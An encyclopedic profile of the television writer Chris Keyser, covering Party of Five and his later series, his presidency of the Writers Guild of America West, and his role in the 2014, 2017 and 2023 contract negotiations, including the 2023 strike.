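# Chris Keyser: television writer, president of the Writers Guild of America West and co-chair of its contract negotiations

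## Who is Chris Keyser, and what has he written for television?

Chris Keyser (born 1960) is an American television writer and producer who created the Fox family drama *Party of Five* with Amy Lippman. He was president of the Writers Guild of America West, the Los Angeles union of film and television writers, from 2011 to 2015. He also co-chaired its negotiating committees for the 2017 and 2023 contracts, and the 2023 negotiations involved a 148-day strike.

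### How television writers work and bargain

An American television series usually has a showrunner, a writer and its senior producer, who has the final say on scripts, casting and much else. The showrunner hires a group of writers, called the writers' room, who plan the season together and then write individual episodes separately. Freelancers outside the room can also sell a series a single script.

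Most of these writers belong to the Writers Guild of America West or to a separate union, the Writers Guild of America East. The two unions bargain jointly as the Guild. The Alliance of Motion Picture and Television Producers (AMPTP) bargains for the studios and streaming services. The Guild and the AMPTP usually renew their contract, the Minimum Basic Agreement (MBA), every three years. The MBA lists minimums, the lowest fees a company may pay for each kind of writing, but writers can negotiate more for themselves. It also provides for residuals, which are payments to a writer when a company shows or sells finished work again.

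A negotiating committee of writers, led by co-chairs, directs the Guild's side of the talks, and a union staff member is the chief negotiator. If the talks go badly, the Guild can hold a strike authorization vote, in which members decide whether to let their leaders call a strike. The companies use pattern bargaining, which means they settle with one union and offer the others the same terms.

In 2017 Keyser explained how shorter seasons could reduce television writers' weekly pay on Scriptnotes, a podcast by the screenwriters John August and Craig Mazin. The weekly minimum for a television writer was then around $6,500, but agents usually negotiated a fee per episode. On a traditional network season of 22 episodes, each fee covered about two weeks, so the job lasted about 44 weeks. By 2017 two-thirds of series had shorter seasons, of perhaps eight to twelve episodes, but the work could still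 fill most of a year. A writer paid $19,000 an episode earns $9,500 a week if each episode takes two weeks, and roughly the minimum if each takes three. The Guild uses the word "span" for a limit on how many weeks one fee can cover.

A television writer's pay above the minimum generally counts as a producing fee. Companies owe health and pension contributions only on pay for writing, so they have a reason to pay writers as producers as much as they can. Most of Keyser's own credits carry a producer's title.

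### From Harvard to Los Angeles

Keyser grew up on Long Island and went to Harvard, where he was president of the Debate Council by his senior year, according to *The Defender*, Flashner's profile of him in *Emmy* magazine, which ran soon after he won the Guild presidency. The profile calls him a former debate champion, but when August repeated a colleague's belief that he had been national champion, on a 2023 episode of Scriptnotes, Keyser said that he had not and that for most of his time he "wasn't a really good debater". He had started with policy debate, a very fast form that he likened to speed chess, and lost interest in the competition. Public debating suited him better. At 23 he spoke at the Oxford Union in a debate that American public television broadcast, and much later he spent about ten years coaching schoolchildren.

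He went on to Harvard Law School and expected to become a lawyer. In his last year there, he took a playwriting class. Lippman, a senior studying English, was also in the class, as were Greg Daniels, who later developed the American version of *The Office*, and Conan O'Brien. Lippman already knew she wanted to write for a living. "It had never occurred to Chris to be a writer," she told Flashner.

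After graduation Lippman wrote for the soap operas *Loving* and *Santa Barbara*, and Keyser became a political speechwriter in Washington. WGBH's biographical note *Christopher Keyser* lists him as chief speechwriter for the 1988 presidential campaign of Bruce Babbitt, a former governor of Arizona. Early that year Keyser and Lippman both moved to Los Angeles to try screenwriting, shortly before a Writers Guild strike that lasted much of 1988. By the autumn Keyser was thinking of going back east to work for Michael Dukakis, the Democratic nominee. Then, in Flashner's account, the film producer Laurence Mark called and paid for an option to buy one of his scripts, and Keyser stayed in Los Angeles.

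The law degree helped the pair get into legal dramas, as Weingarden (1998) reported in *It's Their Party*, based on an interview with them for *The Jewish News*. They wrote as freelancers for NBC's *L.A. Law*, their first credit, and ABC's *Equal Justice*. They then joined the staff of *Eddie Dodd*, another ABC legal series, and *Sisters*, an NBC family drama where they rose to co-executive producers.

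### *Party of Five*

Fox wanted a companion or successor to its teenage hit *Beverly Hills, 90210*, and the idea of children living without parents came from the network. Sandy Grushow, then a senior Fox executive, recalled in *It's a Goodbye 'Party' for the Salingers*, a May 2000 Los Angeles Times retrospective, that he had pitched a group of children who lose their parents in an accident and have to raise themselves. But Keyser told Flashner that the network had imagined a comedy about teenagers on the loose, "kids driving across the Golden Gate Bridge at 1 a.m." It seems fair to credit Grushow with the idea of orphaned children, and the writers with taking their grief seriously.

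The series begins six months after a drunk driver killed the parents of the five Salinger children in San Francisco. Charlie, who is 24 and unreliable, becomes legal guardian to Bailey (16), Julia (15), Claudia (11, a gifted violinist) and the baby, Owen. Lippman said she and Keyser liked that the eldest was not the most responsible and that the most maternal of the five was a boy, Bailey. In the first episode, Charlie loses a large part of the family's money in a bad investment while Bailey, who keeps the accounts, interviews nannies.

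Critics mostly approved of the series. On the day of the premiere, September 12, 1994, the Los Angeles Times review *‘Party’ Shows Class; ‘Blue Skies’ Cloudy* called the hour "a bit gooey" and the younger children implausibly wise, but judged the series honest about emotion. John J. O'Connor of *The New York Times*, quoted on Rotten Tomatoes, thought the writers had overcome an "off-putting concept" by making the characters credible.

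*Party of Five* ranked 99th of 103 series in its first season, according to the retrospective, and Lippman told Weingarden that "we came within two days of being canceled." *TV Guide* named it the best show its readers were not watching, and fans wrote to Fox in large numbers. The risk of cancellation lasted until halfway through the second season, according to The DVD Journal, when the series won the 1996 Golden Globe for best television drama against *NYPD Blue* and *ER*. In March 1997 it still ranked only around 53rd, Bonko (1997) reported in *The Virginian-Pilot*, and fans were again asking whether they should write to the network. Keyser told him that the producers were not worried. One reason for confidence was that the series had the young, mostly female audience that Fox and its advertisers wanted, as the Los Angeles Times (1997) pointed out that month. By the autumn of 1998 the series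 was due to go into syndication, the sale of old episodes to other broadcasters, which is when residuals begin to matter to the episodes' writers.

Keyser and Lippman wrote the tenth episode, "Thanksgiving", which aired on November 14, 1994. Walter Alcott, the driver who killed the parents, is out on parole and asks to see the children. The four who are old enough to understand each meet him separately. Claudia goes to the bookshop he manages to see what he looks like. Bailey tells Alcott that he wants him to suffer as they have. Julia is angry at first but ends by trying to comfort him. "We're going to be OK," she says. "The five of us." Charlie meets him last, and they talk almost casually about moving on.

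Because Alcott is sorry and has already been to prison, the children have nothing left to demand that he could give. No court will rule and no sibling speaks for the rest, so the audience learns more about the child than about Alcott from each meeting. The audience will expect Bailey's anger, and ending the episode on it would have made this a story about blame. Julia's scene comes afterward and shows a girl of 15 looking after the adult who orphaned her. Video Librarian's *Party of Five*, a review of the first season on DVD, singles out the episode as the series' best case for the strength of family ties.

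Keyser and Lippman won the 1995 Humanitas Prize for "Thanksgiving." The prize is a cash award to writers whose screen work "enriches and enlightens" its audience (Los Angeles Times, 1994). The newspaper's later retrospective mistakenly dates the award to 1994. That year's winners were due in July, and the episode didn't air until November.

Over six seasons, Bailey became an alcoholic, Charlie had cancer, and Julia had a violent boyfriend. Some critics found it too much, and Film Freak Central's *Party of Five*, a hostile DVD review, contains the line "Day or night in Partyworld, it's always afterschool." Matthew Fox, who played Charlie, said he would have liked a break between the alcoholism and the cancer. In the 1997 interview, Lippman argued that a hospital series can get its drama from new patients, while everything worth dramatizing in *Party of Five* had to happen to the same five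 people. Keyser added that "you're not going to get excited watching Claudia get a cavity filled." Their argument explains why the show had so many disasters better than it justifies them.

The method worked best when the writers slowed the story down, as in a February 1997 episode in which the family confronts Bailey about his drinking, almost in real time and almost entirely in the living room. Kim (1997) gave the episode three stars out of four in *A sober 'Party of Five'*, a review for the *Chicago Sun-Times*, and described Bailey staring vacantly at his brother and sisters as they spoke. Keyser told Bonko that the characters sometimes had no idea what to do in a crisis because they had nobody older to advise them, and so the producers took risks with them. He had not considered softening the drinking story to improve the ratings.

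Fox ended the series on May 3, 2000, after 142 episodes. The network had moved it out of its Wednesday slot at the start of the last season, and the ratings fell below even those of the first year. Earlier in 2000, Scott Wolf and Neve Campbell, who played Bailey and Julia, told the producers they would not sign for a seventh season. Keyser had been planning a version about Charlie's new family, but the ratings were too low to justify it. He and Lippman, who had written nothing for the series since the middle of season five, came back to write the finale and modelled it on their pilot.

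### The later series

Keyser and Lippman had stepped back from *Party of Five* partly because they were running two series at once. The other was *Significant Others* (Fox, 1998), which lasted six episodes and was about people in their twenties who do not know what to do with their lives. They wrote every script for it and let the *Party of Five* staff take on more of the work on that show, though they still read each of its scripts and went to every story meeting.

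Their next series, the spin-off *Time of Your Life* (Fox, 1999–2000), follows Bailey's former girlfriend Sarah, played by Jennifer Love Hewitt, as she moves to New York to look for her biological father. Keyser promised newcomers that "you can come to this show fresh", and the writers had Sarah explain her situation to someone at an airport baggage carousel in the first scene, according to The Seattle Times' *Hewitt Headlines `Party Of Five' Spinoff On FOX* (1999). The series ran against ABC's quiz *Who Wants to Be a Millionaire* and ended after one season. Discussing this with Flashner, Keyser said that *Party of Five* had been "just as likely to have failed as succeeded."

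He then left television for some years to write films. He and Lippman returned in 2010 to supervise *Lone Star*, a Fox drama created by Kyle Killen about a Texan con man. It received some of the best reviews of the pair's career, but Fox dropped it after two episodes. Keyser began his first term as Guild president the following year. In 2013, during his second term, he and Sydney Sidner started on a new version of *Charmed* for CBS, which the network abandoned in 2014. Other writers created the version that aired in 2018.

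Since then, he has worked mostly without Lippman. He was an executive producer of *The Last Tycoon* (Amazon, 2016–17), which Billy Ray adapted from F. Scott Fitzgerald's unfinished novel about 1930s Hollywood. Ray was also one of Keyser's co-chairs in the 2017 contract talks.

Keyser created *The Society*, which Netflix released in May 2019. In the series, a town's teenagers come home to find that every adult has vanished, and they have to work out how to govern and feed themselves. Keyser was returning to the subject of children without parents 25 years after *Party of Five*. Netflix renewed the series in July 2019 but reversed the decision in August 2020, citing the costs and scheduling problems of the pandemic.

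Keyser and Lippman reunited to develop a remake of *Party of Five* (Freeform, 2020), which Lippman oversaw. In this version, which ran for one season, the parents are alive, but the government has deported them to Mexico. Keyser was next the showrunner of *Julia*, a comedy-drama created by Daniel Goldfarb, with Sarah Lancashire as the television cook Julia Child. HBO Max released its two seasons in 2022 and 2023, the second some weeks after the writers' strike ended.

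### Scripts as emotional arguments

Keyser rarely offers theories of writing. He came closest in the 2023 conversation on Scriptnotes, when August asked about debate. Keyser said he had come to think of scripts as "making emotional arguments", though he expected his friends to laugh at him for it. August took this to mean that a scene is a small debate in which one character wins the other over, but Keyser replied that he didn't think of it "quite that way".

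Keyser saw a likeness between debating and screenwriting partly because both have time limits and require exact words. He also compared them in terms of what he called weight. A debater has to know which arguments matter most, and a writer has to find what carries the most feeling in a scene and get to it, preferably in a way the audience hasn't foreseen. "You don't want to write the scene that everyone expects," he said. Julia's meeting with Alcott in "Thanksgiving" fits that description well, though he wasn't talking about that episode. Nobody wins anything in the scene, and its weight is in Julia telling Alcott that the five of them will be all right.

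## How did Keyser lead the Guild before 2023?

### The 2011 election

In 2009 Keyser ran for secretary-treasurer of WGA West and lost to David N. Weiss, 1,114 votes to 976, SHOOTonline reported. He won a seat on the board a year later. He had also served on the 2004 negotiating committee and as a trustee of the pension and health plan, but he was still little known when the union's nominating committee asked him to run for president in 2011.

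His opponent, Patric Verrone, wrote for the animated comedy *Futurama* and had already served two terms as president. Verrone had led the 100-day strike of 2007–08, which brought work made for the internet under the MBA. Many former strike captains were still loyal to him. Others blamed him for a costly failure to organize reality television and for bad relations with the Directors Guild of America (DGA).

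In the Los Angeles Times' *Bid to lead writers guild casts spotlight on Chris Keyser*, Keyser agreed that the Guild was strong only if the companies believed it could strike. But he thought "saber-rattling" could cut real negotiations short, and that Verrone would struggle to be "a plausible negotiating partner" for companies he had led a strike against. *Candidates square off in WGA, West presidential election contest* quotes Keyser's statement to members, in which he warned against "our own version of political dynasties". His own program, which he called "a kind of ward politics", was modest. He wanted the union to get writers paid on time and stop companies from asking for free scripts.

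Verrone answered that the companies cared little who the president was and looked at whether the union was prepared and had leverage. He found it "an amusing notion" that members should choose the candidate management preferred. Alfredo Barrios Jr., a supporter, argued that the Guild had negotiated pragmatically for the 20 years between the strikes of 1988 and 2007–08 and had lost ground throughout.

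Both men wanted a credible threat but disagreed about how openly to make it. August (2011), in *WGA Elections, 2011 Edition*, gave the clearest argument for Keyser's side. He argued that Verrone had left the writers "boxed in" by talking for months as if their only choices were to strike or cave in. In his account, the companies therefore opened the 2007 talks with an offer full of rollbacks (cuts to terms the writers already had) and then settled separately with the directors.

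Keyser won the Guild presidency with 1,221 votes, or 60%, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Writers Guild of America, West elects Chris Keyser as president*. Most members of the 2007–08 strike's negotiating committee had backed him.

### Two terms as president

Keyser ran unopposed in 2013, as TheWrap reported in *WGA West Elects Officers and Board of Directors*. The union's rules barred him from a third term in 2015, and his vice president, Howard Rodman, succeeded him.

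Keyser had promised to deal with late pay, but he made little progress on it. The Guild asked agents to report when writers delivered drafts and when they were paid, so that the union could pursue the studios itself and spare agents the argument. Keyser later said that all the agencies agreed but "almost no one ever followed up". Craig Mazin was more critical when he spoke to Keyser on Scriptnotes in 2017. He said screenwriters already gave the Guild both dates on their dues forms, and the staff had done nothing with them. Keyser replied that the forms arrived at least a quarter too late to help, but Mazin said he would still prefer that to the Guild never acting.

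Free rewrites were harder to stop because writers often go along with them. A studio typically guarantees a screenwriter one draft and pays half the fee at the start. The producer then asks for changes before the studio sees the script, and Mazin had heard of writers doing nine or ten drafts this way. Keyser and David Young, the union's executive director and chief negotiator, argued in a presentation to members that drafts were no longer a good measure of the work and that the Guild should consider pay based on time. Many writers objected. Mazin thought studios would use weekly pay to push everyone toward the minimum. Keyser also recognized that a writer whose ten weeks were up might well want to work an eleventh for free to get the script right. The Guild dropped the idea for films, but it came back in 2017 as the limit on span in television.

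Keyser could do very little about the shortage of film work, and he had said so in his candidate statement: "We cannot demand that companies make more movies". Studios released 296 films in 2006 and 167 in 2016, according to LAist. Verrier reported in *Howard Rodman elected as president of the Writers Guild of America, West* that the number of writers working in features fell by more than 11% in 2014 and their earnings by 9.9%. Keyser also lobbied on the structure of the industry, warning the Senate Judiciary Committee in June 2014 about AT&T's merger with the satellite broadcaster DirecTV. According to TheWrap, he argued that "the power to control the pipeline actually trumps the power to create".

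The most lasting work of Keyser's presidency may have been a list of long-term problems. At a breakfast during those years, David Goodman, a later president, told Keyser that nothing would happen unless he came up with an agenda. Keyser recalled on Scriptnotes in 2023 that the two of them, Young and others settled on several problems, including how companies measured and paid for writers' work, the conflicting interests of writers' agents, and the lack of a common bargaining strategy among the writers', directors' and actors' unions.

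### The 2014 contract

Keyser was president during the 2014 talks and took part in them, but Chip Johannessen and Billy Ray co-chaired the committee. Young was the negotiator.

The companies opened by asking for about $60 million in rollbacks, including cuts to the health and pension plans and lower pay for some screenwriters. They did so even though the Guild now had a moderate president, which weakens August's 2011 argument. Johannessen and Ray wrote to the members listing the rollbacks, and the companies eventually withdrew them all. In *The Deal with the Deal* (2014), an episode of Scriptnotes, Keyser said the companies had "rightly" believed that the Guild could win a strike vote. Mazin, an early supporter of Keyser's, called this walking softly with a big stick, and thought it disproved the saying that the Guild never won anything good without a strike. But by Keyser's account the threat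 of a strike was what worked, and Verrone could have made the same argument.

Much of the contract followed the directors' deal. Minimums generally rose by 2.5% in the first year and 3% in each of the next two, according to WGA East's *2014 WGA MBA Summary*. For the first time, the MBA set minimums for expensive original series on subscription streaming services such as Netflix. Terms were comparable to network prime time for the larger productions and to basic cable for the others. The first payment covered a year on the service, and residuals began after that.

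The Guild also won limits on options and exclusivity, which the MBA had never covered. A company with an option on a writer can call that writer back for the next season ahead of any other employer. An exclusivity clause forbids other work in the meantime. Under the old network calendar, writers waited about two months between seasons. With short seasons, they could wait six months or more without pay, and another series had little reason to hire someone who might leave halfway through.

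From January 2015, companies could no longer demand exclusivity between seasons from a writer who had earned less than $200,000 from the series in the last contract year. They could keep an option on the writer for 90 days without paying. After that, they had to pay a third of the weekly minimum to keep the option. If they did not pay and the writer got another offer, they had to put the writer back to work within 14 days or let the writer go. The limits did not apply to series of 22 episodes or more, or to anyone who had worked at least 40 weeks in the year.

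Three years later Keyser conceded that 90 days was a long time. He said most writers could not fit in a second job that year if every company used all of it. He thought the clause had done more good by changing what studios considered normal, and that they now held writers much less often.

Members ratified the contract with 1,175 of 1,193 votes (98.5%), Eggerton reported in *WGA Members OK New AMPTP Contract*. Few members voted, though Keyser had asked for a good turnout to show the companies that writers were united. He had also argued that members who stay quiet may simply think things are going well, which could explain the low turnout.

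### The strike vote and the health plan in 2017

Keyser held no office by 2017, but he joined Ray and Johannessen as a co-chair of the negotiating committee. Young again did most of the talking in the negotiations. Verrone and Barrios also served on the committee.

The staff first brought the co-chairs a long list of proposals, and all three said it was too much. Keyser wanted members to understand what they were fighting for. The companies then proposed cuts to the health plan, and Keyser later said, "They gave us the story that we didn't have."

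In April the committee asked members to authorize a strike. Turnout was 67.5%, and 96.3% of the 6,310 voters said yes, according to the committee's email, reprinted in *WGA Strike Authorization Vote Results* (2017). Members cast more than five times as many ballots as in the 2014 ratification. August and Mazin had both planned to vote yes, though on Scriptnotes they called such votes a strange bit of "negotiation theater" and Mazin wanted the Guild to stop holding them.

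The timing of the 2017 strike vote fits the position Keyser had run on six years earlier, when he opposed saber-rattling, although a public strike vote is hard to call quiet diplomacy. The committee held the vote during talks and announced the result a week before the contract expired, whereas August had complained that under Verrone the threats started months before negotiations began. Keyser has described 2017 as the first time members gave a committee the power to call a strike without voting to strike. He may be overstating how new this was, because WGA East's *History of WGA Contract Negotiations and Gains* lists a strike vote in 1977 that also ended in a settlement.

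The two sides needed a ten-minute extension past midnight on May 1 to finish. In a letter to members that TheWrap published in *Read WGA's Letter Detailing $130 Million in Gains From New Contract* (2017), the committee gave the Guild's own estimate that the deal was worth $130 million more than "the pattern we were expected to accept".

The companies raised their health contribution from 9.5% of writers' covered earnings to 10.5%, then 11% and 11.5%. Keyser acknowledged that this was "in some sense our own money". Minimums had been rising by around 3% a year, but in the new contract most of them rose by 2%, 2.5% and 2.5%, according to WGA East's *Summary of the 2017 MBA*. These raises fell short of 3% by one point in the first year and half a point in each of the next two, the same amounts by which the health contribution rose.

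Keyser still thought the exchange was fair. Raising the minimum doesn't increase what a company pays a writer already earning $10,000 a week, but the company pays health contributions for everyone. The committee had wanted new money for the health plan and did not get it.

### How the limit on span worked

LAist reported that writer-producers' median income had fallen by 23% between 2013 and 2016, and the Guild largely blamed short seasons. About 1,000 television writers had answered each of two surveys on their pay. The remedy was a rule that one episode's fee could cover at most 2.4 weeks of work.

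The writer in the earlier example, paid $19,000 an episode, earns $190,000 for ten episodes. If the work takes 30 weeks, that comes to about $6,333 a week, slightly under the minimum at the time. Under the new rule, each fee covers 2.4 weeks, so ten fees cover only 24 weeks. For 30 weeks, the company owes 12.5 fees, or $237,500, which is about $7,917 a week. It can avoid the extra $47,500 by letting the writer go after week 24. Keyser expected some companies to do that and did not mind much, since the writer could then look for a second job.

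The rule covered only producer-level writers who were guaranteed less than $350,000 a year before script fees, on series of up to 12 episodes on the broadcast networks or 14 on cable and streaming. The earnings limit left out many showrunners and co-executive producers. Keyser attributed the 12-episode limit to companies that still made traditional network series, for which 13 episodes had long been the usual first order. He said those companies were willing to solve a new problem for the Guild but not an old one. The rule applied to contracts signed from May 2018 onward, and Keyser already knew of a studio that had asked a writer to sign for two years to keep her on the old terms.

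He also worried that shorter jobs would weaken writers' training. When a writers' room finishes the scripts before filming starts, the writers leave without seeing a set or an editing room, so they do not learn to run a show. On *The Last Tycoon*, he and Ray kept each writer on until that writer's episode had finished shooting. The Guild could not require other showrunners to do this.

Keyser told August and Mazin that he wanted to talk about "why we failed in some ways". The committee had asked for an unusually large rise in minimums and did not get one. It asked for paid parental leave and got eight weeks of unpaid, job-protected leave. It also wanted a guaranteed second draft for lower-paid screenwriters. That proposal stayed on the table until the last minutes, but the companies refused it, and Keyser admitted that members would not have gone on strike for it.

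Mazin, who had written the proposal, was not satisfied. He said that "we mobilize for war" when television writers send in bad survey results, but that the Guild shrugs when screenwriters do. Keyser answered that the committee had tried to be honest about what it could win, and that changes in television had given the committee an opening. This was a reasonable tactic, but it gave screenwriters little reason to expect better next time. They waited until 2023 for the second draft. The television clauses improved sooner. The 2020 contract raised the main earnings limit on span to $400,000 and cut the free hold from 90 days to 60, according to WGA East's *Summary of the 2020 MBA*.

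### The campaign against packaging fees

The 2017 deal depended on agents, who negotiate whatever a writer earns above the minimum, and Keyser wanted them to insist on contracts that stated a weekly salary. By 2019 he believed they were letting writers lose what the deal had gained them. He became a co-chair of the committee negotiating with the agencies, as Scriptnotes noted in *The Future of the Industry* (2019), alongside the writers David Shore and Meredith Stiehm. Goodman, by then president of WGA West, gave the main speech making the case to members.

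An agent traditionally takes 10% of what a client earns. In television, the large agencies had mostly replaced this with a packaging fee, which the studio pays. Keyser explained the usual formula on Scriptnotes. The agency gets about 3% of the license fee (what a network pays for the show), which usually comes to between $30,000 and $100,000 an episode. Another 3% is deferred, and the agency often never collects it. The agency also gets 10% of the adjusted gross, a share of what the show later earns. In return, the writer pays no commission.

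The writer on $19,000 an episode for ten episodes would owe an agent $19,000 in commission, while the lowest packaging fee in Keyser's range is $300,000. If the agent wins this writer a raise of $1,000 an episode, the agency earns another $1,000 over the season on commission but nothing more on a packaging fee. Mazin asked listeners to imagine a studio that wants a writer to take a pay cut so that a show can come back. An agent with a package has a reason to agree to the cut, whereas one on commission has a reason to refuse it.

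Agencies defended the fees as payment for packaging, which meant bringing a writer, a director and actors together on one project. But they often charged a fee without doing this, as KCRW reported in *TV Package Fees*. Keyser did not object to agents putting people together, but he thought the ordinary 10% commission from each client already paid for it.

The Guild's other target was production companies with ties to the agencies, such as Endeavor Content (linked to WME) and wiip (CAA). A writer working for one of these companies was in effect working for the agency. Defenders said the companies offered writers better terms and nobody had to accept them. Keyser conceded that the early deals might be good, perhaps even "loss leaders", and said he welcomed new buyers as long as they were truly separate from the agencies. He cited the precedent of MCA, then the largest talent agency, which the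 Justice Department forced in 1962 to choose between representing talent and owning Universal.

The conflict of interest is clear, but the Guild had weaker evidence of what it cost writers. Keyser again cited the 23% fall in income, which the Guild had used in 2017 to show the harm done by short seasons. Both causes may have contributed, and the figure cannot show how much of the loss was the agents' fault.

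The Guild had a strong legal position. Under labor law, it alone may negotiate for writers, and agents need its permission to do so. The agreement granting that permission was then more than 40 years old and due to expire on April 6, 2019. If talks failed and members voted in favor, the Guild could impose a code of conduct and bar any agency that refused to sign it. Most agencies refused, and the writers fired their agents all at once, according to *Planet Money (Rerun 21 Apr 2021)*, a listener's summary of an NPR program. The head of one smaller agency gave in soon afterward and thought that doing so had been good for business.

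Some members, including showrunners, wished the Guild had never started the campaign. Opponents ran for union office while it was going on, and Goodman had to stand for re-election, which Keyser apologetically compared to Lincoln's position in 1864. The campaign was still under way during the 2020 contract talks. Keyser said in 2023 that the Guild had eventually limited agencies' ability to take money from the studios or own studios themselves.

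Keyser has called the campaign "maybe the most important thing the Guild has done". He thought a quarrel with prominent showrunners might have split the union twenty years earlier. This time the showrunners had one vote each, like everyone else, and the Guild held together. August added that members got used to organizing for themselves, such as by holding events to help writers find jobs without agents. Both men were speaking just after serving together on the negotiating committee during the 2023 strike, and they had reason to see the earlier fight as preparation. The campaign was also less demanding for writers than a strike. Keyser had said "No one will be asked to walk off a job" on Scriptnotes in 2019, during a discussion of members' anxiety.

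## What did Keyser do in the 2023 strike, and what did the strike win?

Keyser returned in 2023 to co-chair the negotiating committee with David Goodman. Ellen Stutzman, a member of the Guild's staff, was chief negotiator, as Young had been in 2014 and 2017. Keyser took part in the talks, but his most visible job was explaining them to members. August called him the committee's "chief orator" on Scriptnotes that October. Keyser wrote the speeches himself, with notes from the staff, the board and a committee he likened to a 40-person writers' room. The first speech went through 22 drafts.

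### What streaming had done to writers' work

The Guild had other complaints besides short seasons. Companies had started to hire a few writers for a "development room" or "mini room", which plans a series before anyone has ordered it. These jobs were short and paid everyone much the same, so showrunners tended to fill them with experienced people. Comedy-variety writers on streaming services lacked the minimums that protected most other writers. Screenwriters' pay, adjusted for inflation, had fallen by 14% in five years, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Despite streaming boom, median writer pay has fallen in last decade* (2023), which drew on the Guild's research. The limit on span still did not cover 40% of the executive producers and showrunners on short series.

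The studios answered that streaming had also created income for writers. *Are streaming residuals being slashed* describes their view that serialized dramas, which used to earn little or nothing from repeats, now earned residuals. That is a fair point about old work, but it doesn't address the complaint about how many weeks a writer worked for one fee.

The Guild had meant to raise all this in 2020, but it could not threaten a strike during the pandemic. Keyser thought the delay hurt writers because the companies treat a clause as settled once writers have accepted it through several contracts. By 2023 the list of demands was long. Almost 7,000 members answered a survey, and the committee spent a month or more turning the answers into proposals. It discussed at length whether the minimum size of a writers' room should depend on a show's budget or its number of episodes.

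In 2017 Keyser told the staff that their list of demands was too long to explain. In 2023 he still thought a long list was risky, because the companies could concede one item after another until members were no longer willing to strike for the rest. But he saw no way to shorten it, because the strike would depend on younger members, and he did not think they would have fought for an agenda that mostly helped showrunners. The committee therefore promised to leave no group of writers out.

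### Preparing members for a strike

Keyser gave the first speech at meetings in February and March, after trying it on small groups. It described the kinds of writers who had answered the survey: a screenwriter whose final payment depended on yet another free rewrite, a staff writer who stayed at the lowest level year after year, and a writer who went from a 10-week job to a 12-week job to a 20-week job. August thought this worked because members recognized themselves and could also imagine being one of the others. Members kept asking for a slogan, and the closest Keyser came was a line about putting money back in writers' pockets and power back in their hands.

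Keyser spent much of the speech predicting what would happen next. He warned that the companies would call streaming a failing business, and that some people would say they wanted a strike. He also told members that the directors would settle first and that the writers would have to stay on strike when they did. Debaters habitually answer an argument before the other side makes it, but Keyser valued doing so more for the trust it earned. Members later told him, "You told us what was going to happen, and then it happened." He admitted that the companies had made their actions easier to predict by doing what they had always done.

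Two months before the contract expired, the committee argued over how much to say about a strike. Keyser told members that "a strike is a brutal thing and it's not always a fair thing", and that it was all right to be afraid. Some colleagues thought this went too far. Keyser compared talking to members about a strike to raising children, where he thought it best to talk about everything. He also thought members needed time to get used to the idea of striking. Twelve years earlier he had campaigned against saber-rattling. This warning was more public than the one he had helped give in 2017, and it came much further ahead of the contract's expiration.

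By the time of the strike authorization meetings, the companies had offered modest raises and a few extras. Unlike in 2017, they had not proposed a cut to the health plan that would anger members, and the committee said so. Keyser thought the Guild had gone too far in 2017 in presenting a yes vote as a way to avoid a strike, so this time the speakers warned that a strike might follow. He had told the committee to prepare for a late offer that would be hard to accept or refuse, but none came. He concluded only three or four days before the deadline that the companies were not going to bargain seriously.

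The writers walked out on May 2. The Guild published a two-page list of its proposals and the companies' replies, and Keyser counted the day it did so among the most important of the campaign. The replies were so far from the proposals that members could see why they were on strike. But many members took the opening proposal on the size of writers' rooms as the least the Guild would accept, and the leaders spent about two months explaining that it wasn't.

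Soon after the walkout, Keyser spoke to members at the Shrine Auditorium in Los Angeles and turned from grievances to power. "Our employers give up nothing in negotiations out of fairness or compassion," he said. The companies would agree, he told them, only when they understood the cost of refusing. He still needed to appeal to fairness to keep the writers united. Young used to complain, half admiringly, that only writers would tell their union not to ask for something because they didn't deserve it.

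Keyser also named Carol Lombardini, the AMPTP's president, in a speech for the first time at the Shrine. He found it useful to have a villain and wanted the AMPTP to be that villain, because he expected to settle with the companies' chief executives in the end.

### Why the directors' deal did not isolate the writers

Keyser believed the companies had been content to let the writers strike, planning to settle with the directors and then the actors before offering the writers the same terms with a few additions. This tactic, called pattern bargaining, is most effective against a union that is left to bargain alone. The directors did settle in June, but their contract could not set how many writers a series should employ or how many drafts a screenwriter should be paid for. Keyser told The Hollywood Reporter in August that the directors also had not felt they needed a residual tied to viewing.

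The plan failed at its next step when the actors' union, SAG-AFTRA, went on strike in mid-July. Together the two unions had about 170,000 members. Keyser addressed the change in a video that WGA's *Writing Is Our Home* (2023) dates to July 26 and summarizes as an account of the "spectacular failure" of the AMPTP's strategy. He had started the year telling writers that they could win if they held together, whatever anyone else did. In October he said the support of the other entertainment unions had been critical, though nobody can know whether the writers would have won as much without the actors.

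The writers eventually took the same general raises as the directors, and Goodman conceded in TheWrap's *WGA’s Chris Keyser and David Goodman* that they "couldn't completely overthrow" the pattern set by the directors' deal.

### From the August offer to the settlement

On August 4 the two sides met to discuss reopening talks. By Keyser's account, Lombardini said the companies would talk about some things, and Stutzman replied that they would have to talk about everything. The strike reached its 100th day a few days later, and Keyser called it "an anniversary of shame for the AMPTP". He told The Hollywood Reporter that the Guild would negotiate over how to solve the problems it had raised but would not drop any of them. The Guild would also not grant waivers to individual productions, which he thought had caused trouble in 2007–08. It would, however, sign a full contract with any major company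 that broke away.

The companies made a new offer on August 11 and published it on August 22. Movieguide's *WGA Leader Reiterates Union’s Concerns in Special Labor Day Message* reported that writers quickly found loopholes in it. Goodman thought the companies had published the offer to turn members against their leaders.

Keyser answered in a video for Labor Day, September 4. He listed the unresolved issues again and rejected "contract language that has a one-to-one ratio of promises to loopholes". He also thanked the other unions and promised the writers would stand with them when their turn came, according to /Film's *Sorry AMPTP, Your PR Firm Is No Match For WGA's Chris Keyser* (2023). But he was already preparing for a settlement. He said the companies were still bargaining among themselves and "will get there", and he called writers their creative partners.

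Keyser then spoke to several chief executives, including David Zaslav of Warner Bros. Discovery, and Goodman joined several of the calls. Studio sources told TheWrap that Keyser's conversations were key to restarting the talks. Keyser said the executives promised a different proposal and were specific enough for him to believe them. Talks resumed on Wednesday, September 20, and the two sides had a tentative agreement by Sunday. Writers went back to work on September 27 and ratified the contract on October 9, according to *Writers Guild of America Wins* (Eidlin, 2023).

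### What changed between May and September

The comparison below comes from the summary that WGA (2023) gave its members.

| Term | Guild's proposal | Companies' offer, May 1 | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly raises in most minimums | 6%, 5%, 5% | 4%, 3%, 2% | 5%, 4%, 3.5% |
| Writers on a ten-episode season | 8 | None | 5 |
| Guaranteed work once a series is ordered | 3 weeks an episode | None | 20 weeks, or the life of the room if shorter |
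| Extra weekly pay in development rooms | 25% | 5% | 25%, for guarantees under 20 weeks |
| Second paid draft for screenwriters | If paid under 250% of minimum | Only meetings to teach executives about free work | If paid 200% of minimum or less |
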